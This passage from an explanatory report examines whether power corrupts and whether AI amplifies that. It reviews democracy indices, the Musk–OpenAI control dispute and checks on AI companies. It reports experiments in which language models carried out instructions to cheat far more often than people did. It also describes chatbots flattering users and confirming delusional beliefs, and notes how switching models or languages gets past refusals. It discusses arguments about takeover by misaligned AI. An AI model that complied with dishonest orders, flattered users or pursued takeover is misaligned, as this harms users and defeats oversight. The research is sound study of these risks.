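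Some of these figures sound worse than they are. The World Justice Project reports that more than 86 percent of countries have had a sustained five-year decline in at least one safeguard, such as limits on government power, open government or fundamental rights. But if three safeguards were each equally likely to rise or fall, about 88 percent of countries would see at least one fall by chance. The figure is still some cause for concern, because a sustained decline is a stricter test than a simple fall, but it does not mean that safeguards in general have weakened in 86 percent of countries.

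V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks experts to score each country's political institutions. Using its data, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found in *Democracy Report 2026* that legislatures' constraints on the executive had weakened substantially in 21 countries since 2015 and strengthened in only four. They also report that the average person has about as much democracy as in 1978. V-Dem's steering committee gave a calmer account of the same data, pointing out that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both accounts are accurate, but Nord and colleagues weight countries by population, so declines in India and the United States count heavily, while the committee counts each country equally.

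### The dispute over the United States

In V-Dem's data for 2025, the United States' score for liberal democracy fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest fall of any country. The uncertainty range for the new score, 0.51 to 0.62, is well below the previous year's score. The score for constraints by Congress fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over a century, while the score for constraints by the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

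Nord and colleagues argue that the Republican majority in Congress gave up much of its power to President Trump. He signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, mostly on minor matters. His administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and he dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies.

Trump's supporters see many of the same events as a return to accountable government. They argue that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that voters can remove him but not the officials who obstruct him. Voters also elected the Republican majority, which is free to agree with the president. Nord and colleagues call the theory behind this view "fringe", but the Supreme Court gave it some support in 2020, when it ruled that Congress could not protect the head of the federal consumer finance agency from dismissal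 by the president.

The two sides also disagree about Trump's response to the courts. After the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs in early 2026, he insulted the justices and imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law. Critics say he got around the ruling. A defender could answer that he obeyed it and then used another power Congress had given him.

Scores that depend on experts' opinions are open to question. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who also worked on the term-limit study, argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy, and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each indicator independently, which reduces the effect of one expert's bias but not of a political outlook that most of them share.

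However, Pew Research Center compared three other evaluations and found that all showed American democracy weakening over the past decade, with notable declines in 2025. The World Justice Project surveys ordinary households as well as experts, so it depends less on expert opinion. It ranked the United States 27th of 143 countries in 2025, after the sixth-largest fall that year, according to Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds*. The Indian Express' *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026) reports that the country ranked 30th in 2026. The evidence that checks have weakened is therefore fairly strong, though nobody can measure exactly how much.

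Congress still has nearly all the powers Madison gave it, but many of its members lack the motive to use them because they depend on the president's supporters to win their party's nomination. Madison expected legislators to defend the legislature, but a congressman may now gain more by helping a president of his own party than by defending Congress against him. Hume had seen this danger more clearly. He thought that people will do things for a party that they would be ashamed to do alone.

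A Congress that agrees with the president has no reason to stop him, so its inaction does not always mean a check has failed. A better test is whether its members resist when a president overrides a decision Congress itself has made, for instance by refusing to spend money it has approved. Voters can also change who has a motive to resist. V-Dem's experts score elections only in years when a country holds them, so its election scores for 2025 still describe the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. They regard the November 2026 congressional elections as decisive.

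## People who delegate to AI or take its advice

Madison's checks work only if some of the people a ruler depends on refuse to cooperate. Someone who can hand work to AI depends on fewer people and may hear less disagreement. Researchers have begun to test how delegating to AI and taking its advice affect people's conduct. So far they have studied ordinary users doing short tasks for small sums, and have not given anyone lasting power over others. Their experiments can show how AI affects people in general, but not whether it affects powerful people differently.

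### Dice rolls reported by a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans played a dice game similar to the one in the hypocrisy experiments. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so someone who claimed ten sixes gained 25 cents by lying. Because the researchers knew the true rolls, they could tell who had lied.

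Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of three ways to instruct it.

| Method | What participants did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No program | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Chose a number to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Examples | Picked one of three sets of sample reports to train the program | 50% |
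| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first.

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes rules has to tell the program to report a six when the roll is a one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. In Bendahan and colleagues' model, the vague instruction would lower the discomfort *c* without anyone gaining power or changing character.

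The figure for the dial probably exaggerates this effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so random choices would have been honest 14 percent of the time, which is about what the researchers found. Some participants may also have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. The fall from 95 to 75 percent is smaller but more convincing, because participants in that group had to enter a false rule to cheat.

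### Who carries out a dishonest order?

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a person and one for a language model. By their own account, participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, about equally often for people and machines. In a similar experiment, participants' reported earnings were taxed at 35 percent, and the tax went to the Red Cross. Participants asked machines to cheat slightly more than people, wanting machines to declare 83 percent of the income on average and people 85 percent.

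Machines and people differed much more in how they responded to the instructions. Other participants were asked to carry them out, and in the dice game they could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. Across the two tasks, people followed only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Four language models followed about 95 percent of them in the dice game and 60 percent in the tax task. In the dice game, the gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and gave machines those written for people, so the wording did not explain it.

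Reluctant subordinates can limit what a ruler does, as officials in Jiangxi did during the Great Leap Forward. If a fraud needs five people, and each independently agrees 40 percent of the time, all five will agree about once in 100 attempts. With five machines that each agree 95 percent of the time, that rises to about 77 in 100.

The calculation overstates the chance that a person will refuse, because a ruler can choose willing subordinates and replace those who refuse. It may also overstate the chance that at least one of five machines will refuse, because copies of the same model are likely to give the same answer. The participants who refused risked at most 50 cents, while an official who refuses may lose his job or his life. But real orders can do far more harm than a false dice report, so people have a stronger reason to refuse them.

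People also seem to look for compliant agents. In another study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to choose whoever would give away the least.

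The language models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings would reduce cheating. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the dice, added at the end of the user's message. However, a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, but the other three still mostly cheated.

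Some evidence is less discouraging. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people treated a partner's language model about equally well whether the partner had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random. Delegation may do the most harm when people can profit from cheating and can give vague instructions.

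### Advice as encouragement and excuse

AI can also affect conduct by giving advice. For *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), researchers collected advice on a dice game from a language model and from people. Some of it told players outright to report the highest number whatever they rolled. People who read dishonest advice from AI lied more for money, according to Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*

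In an experiment by Leib and colleagues, participants could pay to punish others for selfish decisions. They punished selfishness less if the decision-maker had received selfish advice, and more if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from AI or a human made no difference. A manager who asks a chatbot to justify a selfish plan may therefore gain an excuse that other people partly accept, which would weaken accountability.

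AI may be more persuasive when it gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some first heard four other people give the same unpopular answer, while others heard what they believed was an AI give it. The supposed AI influenced participants about as much as the group did when it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning, but less when it gave only an answer. Participants responded aloud soon afterwards, and the study did not test whether their views lasted.

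### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and another to treat them as the opposite.

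After eight rounds of conversation, the flattered users rated themselves about one point higher than the criticised users on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. Even so, they trusted the chatbot 8 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

The effects on judgement were larger when people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. For the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in which they told some readers that the reply came from a person and others that it came from AI. Readers trusted the supposed person more, but flattery affected their judgement about equally either way.

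Like the letter E experiment, these experiments lacked a neutral comparison group. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval. The critical chatbot told people their conduct was unjustified, so it may have lowered their confidence as much as the flattering one raised it. It is also unclear who was right in the real quarrels, so some of the flattered users may have had good reason not to apologise.

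The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view. AI might therefore lead users to neglect other people's viewpoints, an effect that Galinsky and colleagues attributed to power. Nobody has shown, though, that this neglect is why the flattered users were less willing to make amends.

Ordinary chatbots also flatter people without being instructed to. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. The researchers also tested the models on a set of harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that clearly took a side, 47 percent endorsed the action, though a typical model clearly took a side in only about 1,400 of 6,560 replies. These tests ran between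 March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Extreme cases seem to be rare in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them, or their claims to a grand spiritual identity. Like the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, users also tended to prefer what might be bad for them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average.

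Like a courtier, a flattering chatbot gains people's trust by agreeing with them, so a ruler might keep consulting it and ignore harsher advisers. But a courtier may also flatter out of fear and hide what he knows, as Mao's officials did when they kept news of the famine from him. The chatbots in these experiments had only the users' accounts of their quarrels, so the experiments show how approval affects someone's judgement, but not what happens when an adviser withholds bad news.

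### Will AI help people gain power?

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested whether language models help users who openly want to shift power. They sent 576 requests to 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. Some users wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, some wanted someone else to lose power, and some wanted to take another person's power for themselves.

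| Request | Models refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Sensitive requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

The models therefore gave at least some help with about three quarters of the requests to take power from others. They refused more often when more people would lose power, from about 14 percent of requests when the target was an individual to 41 percent when it was a whole society. Refusals did not rise this way for sensitive requests that shifted no power, so the scale of the power grab itself seems to have mattered.

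The user's existing power mattered less. Martorell and colleagues described users as newcomers, established or dominant. The odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step when all three kinds of power request were combined, but the researchers found no clear effect within any one kind. Models were also slightly less willing to help Americans take power from people in other countries than the reverse. Swapping the American and Chinese sides, including their allies, changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

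Requests for power from users who said they were AI agents had about twice the odds of being refused. This might slow down a person who sends an AI agent to negotiate with other AI systems, but the agent could claim to be human.

On average, refusal rates for each kind of request differed by no more than 5 percentage points across the eight languages tested. Individual models varied more, but the languages with the most refusals differed from model to model. Someone whose request is refused in English might succeed in Hindi with one model and in Spanish with another. Switching models may be an easier way to avoid refusal, because average refusal rates ranged from about 1 percent to 35 percent across models.

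These figures describe only the first reply to an artificial request, so a persistent user might get more help. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary test of eight models, turning it on made them refuse less often. The researchers did not measure whether the help would have worked.

AI developers' published rules do not forbid all help with gaining power. According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. PowerBench cannot show whether models follow these rules, because its requests for help gaining power don't involve illegal or harmful methods. A model that helps a user apply for her boss's job breaks neither rule. To test the rule on illegitimate power, researchers would have to vary how the user plans to gain power,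 for example by comparing a candidate who wants to win an election with a general who is planning a coup.

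## Whether the evidence applies to a person amplified by AI

In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned Elon Musk, a fellow founder of OpenAI, that he could become a dictator. They had been negotiating with him over who would control a planned for-profit company. They told him the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

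OpenAI (2024) published this and other emails while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to choose emails that made him look bad. But the warning also appears in the court record, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces without OpenAI's comments.

### How OpenAI's founders divided control

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2017 they believed that building AGI would take billions of dollars of computing, and they discussed creating a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted to be its chief executive. According to a message from Shivon Zilis, his go-between, he also wanted to own 50 to 60 percent of it.

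Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of the company, but that this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would in effect hold three seats. He thought the board might grow to 16 members, which would reduce his share of the votes to 25 percent.

A new board member needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, any two directors could block a new member, so Musk's four could have kept their majority indefinitely. He may have sincerely intended to give up control, but the plan would not have required him to.

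Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". They pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They did not fully trust Altman either, and asked him why being chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI was connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the question of control sooner.

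Musk broke off the talks the same day and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018. A year later OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and put the nonprofit in charge of it.

This arrangement kept Musk from controlling OpenAI but did not restrain Altman for long. The nonprofit's board fired him as chief executive in 2023, and he got his job back days later. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then lost their seats, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The board had the legal power to remove Altman but evidently lacked enough support to make his removal last.

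### What the trial established

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business that made them rich. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he could not have sole control. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but let the charity claim go to trial (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Fortune, 2026).

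In May 2026 a nine-person jury decided within two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. Musk said he would appeal. His antitrust claims in the same court remained open. His companies also have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, and a judge has set that trial for 15 March 2027 (Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026)).

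Altman testified at the trial that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Brockman said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, though in 2017 he and Sutskever had offered to give up their equity if that would keep Musk involved.

Brockman was interested in a for-profit company before he made his fortune, so that interest is not evidence that success changed him. He wrote "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose, in notes from the time of the dispute, which OpenAI published in another post. He may also have wanted one simply because he believed OpenAI needed the money.

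None of the founders gained absolute control over AGI, so we cannot learn from the dispute what such control would have done to them. But people who knew Musk well, and badly wanted to work with him, thought his stated intentions were too weak a safeguard.

### From earlier power holders to amplified ones

The founders' fear was about one man and one company. A more general argument for it runs as follows.

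1. People with power have tended to behave worse when they had more discretion, needed fewer willing helpers, were more distant from the people they affected, or did not have to answer for their conduct.
2. AI gives the people who direct it more discretion.
3. AI lets them act with fewer willing helpers.
4. AI makes them more distant from the people they affect.
5. AI makes it harder to hold them accountable.
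6. People amplified by AI will respond to these conditions much as earlier power holders did.
7. Therefore, people amplified by AI will tend to behave worse than they would have without it.

This argument does not require power to change anyone's character, because greater opportunity could be enough. The evidence for the first premise is strongest for accountability, where it comes from the Brazilian audits and New York's crackdown on diplomats' parking violations. The evidence about helpers is mostly historical.

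AI can increase discretion by making more actions practical. The student leaders in Switzerland took more when they had an extra, more profitable option. Similarly, a factory owner with 2,000 employees can't read all their messages to find out who is organising a union, but an AI system could do it overnight. She would have a new way to use her authority without gaining any new legal powers.

Much of what AI helps a person do, though, does not involve power over other people. A chemist who uses AI to design a better battery imposes nothing on anyone. Also, if the factory workers have AI as good as the owner's, they may discover what she is doing and take her to court.

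Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they thought a company close to building AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. If AI could also do the researchers' work, threatening to leave would give them even less power. The experiments in which language models carried out dishonest orders that most people refused also suggest that a leader would meet less resistance from AI than from people.

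AI systems can also refuse requests. Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of a model refusing a request about power were about 2.7 times as high in government settings as in the average setting. An ordinary user who is refused can only rephrase the request or try another model, but a person who controls an AI company can have the model retrained to comply. That person still depends on engineers, chip suppliers and power stations, so AI reduces the need for willing helpers but doesn't remove it.

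AI could increase or reduce a powerful person's distance from the people their decisions affect. Suppose a housing official used to interview forty families a week, and now signs a list of 3,000 evictions that an AI system has drawn up. She may never think about any of the families on the list. But she could also ask the system to describe each family's circumstances, which her staff never had time to do.

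AI may weaken accountability if people can act faster than courts and auditors can respond, or use a chatbot's advice as an excuse. But it could also strengthen accountability, because an AI system can log every instruction, whereas an order whispered to a clerk leaves no record. The log only helps if outside investigators can read it and the official can't delete it.

AI comes closest to producing all four conditions for someone who controls a leading system, can change what it refuses to do and can keep its records private. It does not produce them automatically, and the argument is much weaker for an ordinary user, who has the same chatbot as everyone else.

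### Power beyond any recorded case

Nobody in the studies or historical cases had the capability that advanced AI might give one person. The students controlled a few dollars, Brazilian mayors controlled a few million, and Mao needed hundreds of thousands of officials to carry out his orders. Predicting how a ruler amplified by AI would behave therefore means extrapolating far beyond the evidence. The effect of power might grow in proportion, level off or change in kind. Even in the laboratory, more power did not always make people behave worse, since Giurge and colleagues found that leaders with three followers took no more than leaders with one.

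An explanation of why power corrupts might help where there are no direct observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, proposed an evolutionary one in 2008. He argued that, among our ancestors, men who used power to take more wives and give their children more food left more descendants. But nobody would have supported a man who announced this plan, and people are imperfect liars. Evolution therefore favoured people who honestly believed that the current leaders were corrupt and that they themselves would rule for everyone's good. Once in power, they enjoyed it and thought they deserved what they took.

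If Yudkowsky is right, a person's sincerity before gaining power is weak evidence of how they will behave afterwards. This would justify Sutskever and Brockman's doubts about Musk's "current intent", and equal doubts about their own. Yudkowsky thought people could resist the temptation, but he advised those who do to look for ways to avoid taking power, rather than conclude that they would make safe rulers.

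The explanation is plausible but hard to test. Yudkowsky acknowledged a serious objection, that hunter-gatherer bands were fairly equal and kept any one man from getting far above the rest, so there may have been few chiefs' privileges for people to evolve a desire for. If most people had a strong tendency to abuse power, it might also appear more reliably when experimenters assign power at random. But these experiments may give people too little power to trigger it, as when someone manages an imaginary gallery for an hour.

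Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, raised a different worry in 2018. Machine learning systems often fail when conditions differ from those in their training, and he suspected that human values have the same weakness. Even an AI system that faithfully served its user might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It might also offer them options that appeal irresistibly to some of their desires, as video games and social media already do to some extent.

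For example, a woman may have sensible views about how to divide her estate between two sons, but those views will not help her much if she can create a million digital people and must decide whether they should inherit too. Because her sense of fairness gives no clear answer, she might do something terrible without greed or contempt for anyone. This would not be corruption as this report defines it, and checks against theft would not prevent it.

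No direct evidence supports Wei Dai's worry, because nobody has faced such choices. People revise their morals when circumstances change, but often over generations. His argument is therefore mainly a reason to gain new powers slowly and to avoid irreversible decisions.

### Human rulers or misaligned AI?

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) tentatively argues that an amplified human might rule worse than a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. Some people think the AI would be worse, even though they accept that an amplified human might rule badly. Davidson's reasons are that evolution often rewarded human selfishness, while developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them closely.

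Davidson adds that the relevant comparison is with the sort of person who would seize power, not the average person. He expects such people to be more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Even if these traits are rare in the population, they could be common among people who try to take over. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 are ruthless, and that 5 percent of them would try to seize power if they could, compared with 0.1 percent of everyone else. Five ruthless people and about ten others would try, so about a third of those trying would be ruthless, compared with 1 percent of the population.

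The selection explanation is more convincing for coups than for promotions. Anderson and colleagues found that selfish, combative people were no more likely than others to gain power at work, where they need colleagues' support. Someone who can take over with the help of AI would need less of that support.

Davidson also suggests that a ruler might behave better once secure. Many people behave badly because it gets them something they want, and a ruler with highly advanced technology and nothing to fear has less to gain from it. Sadistic or vengeful rulers would still have reasons to mistreat people.

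The historical evidence for this hope is weak. Mao was more secure after 1949 than before, but he punished Peng Dehuai and Liu Shaoqi years after they had spoken about his mistakes. Repression also tends to increase as dictators take more power for themselves, though fear of rivals may cause both. Perhaps no real dictator has felt as secure as the one Davidson imagines. A dictator amplified by AI might not either, if rivals could obtain similar AI.

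Online critics of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed mainly with its optimism about AI. One objected that AI systems often learn goals their trainers did not intend. For example, a system trained to spot tumours may learn to spot the rulers in medical photographs instead. An AI powerful enough to take over might therefore pursue a goal no human would value. Another pointed out that developers increasingly train AI by rewarding results, which may make it harder to give a system good values than it was when Davidson's examples were new.

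The critics preferred a human ruler mainly because of the risk of extinction. Most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, whether they want love or want everyone to cower before them, so even a cruel dictator would probably keep some people alive. A tyranny, unlike extinction, can also end.

Others replied that conquerors have spared people partly because they needed them. A dictator who could replace his subjects with obedient, entertaining machines might not need anyone. No one has been in that position, so nobody knows what such a person would do.

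The evidence on human power holders cannot settle this dispute, because half of the dispute is about AI systems that do not exist yet. The evidence does weaken the assumption that a person in control is safe simply because they have human values, since Mao had human values and was still dangerous. The critics' point about permanence is still strong, and it counts against any human ruler who might make their own control permanent.

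### Could AI improve a power holder's judgement?

Some of the harm that rulers do comes from ignorance or poor reasoning, and AI could reduce both. In 1959 an AI system with satellite photographs might have shown Mao that the reported record harvests did not exist. Davidson thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats, but that a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them as well as an AI could. Among unconstrained monarchs, able ones also did more for their states than incapable ones, so a ruler might do more good if AI made them more able.

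But better judgement about how to achieve something does not necessarily lead to better aims, and it would let a ruler with bad aims do more damage. Among the Indian students who played the dice game, the most able applicants for government jobs were about as prone to corruption as the rest.

The ruler also has to want the truth. Mao knew in late 1958 that officials were working peasants to exhaustion, but he still revived the Great Leap Forward after Lushan. A chatbot that flattered him as readily as some flattered people in recent experiments might have made him more confident that Peng was wrong. An honest adviser would be most useful to a ruler who makes innocent mistakes, and least useful to one who punishes bad news or can have the adviser retrained.

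AI could also help the people who restrain rulers. A judge with good AI could read a million pages of government records, and a village could check what its road should have cost. AI might therefore make a society safer if courts, journalists and the rulers' opponents have it too.

### Checks on AI companies in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026).

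Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Signing was voluntary and the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

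Brazilian mayors could not refuse the auditors, because a lottery chose the towns. Avis and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to fear of legal and other consequences outside elections. By contrast, an AI company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Evaluators who work inside a company should notice more than auditors who visit for a week, but a company that let them in voluntarily may be able to send them away. A board committee could face the same difficulty that OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

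Trump had earlier said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, which is a real advantage, but it comes from elections, not from the president's intelligence. Relying on a ruler's personal qualities is closer to Plato's early hopes than to Madison's plan, which accounted for the possibility of clever, dishonest presidents. A strong president who directs advanced AI would also have power amplified by it, and would need guardrails too.

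The proposal that companies slow down together has met a legal obstacle. AI users have brought a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of breaking antitrust law by collaborating to slow AI development. On 27 October 2026 they asked a federal judge in California not to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Antitrust law checks private power by stopping rivals from acting as one. Competition makes it harder for any of these companies to dominate the others, but it also gives each a reason not to slow down alone.
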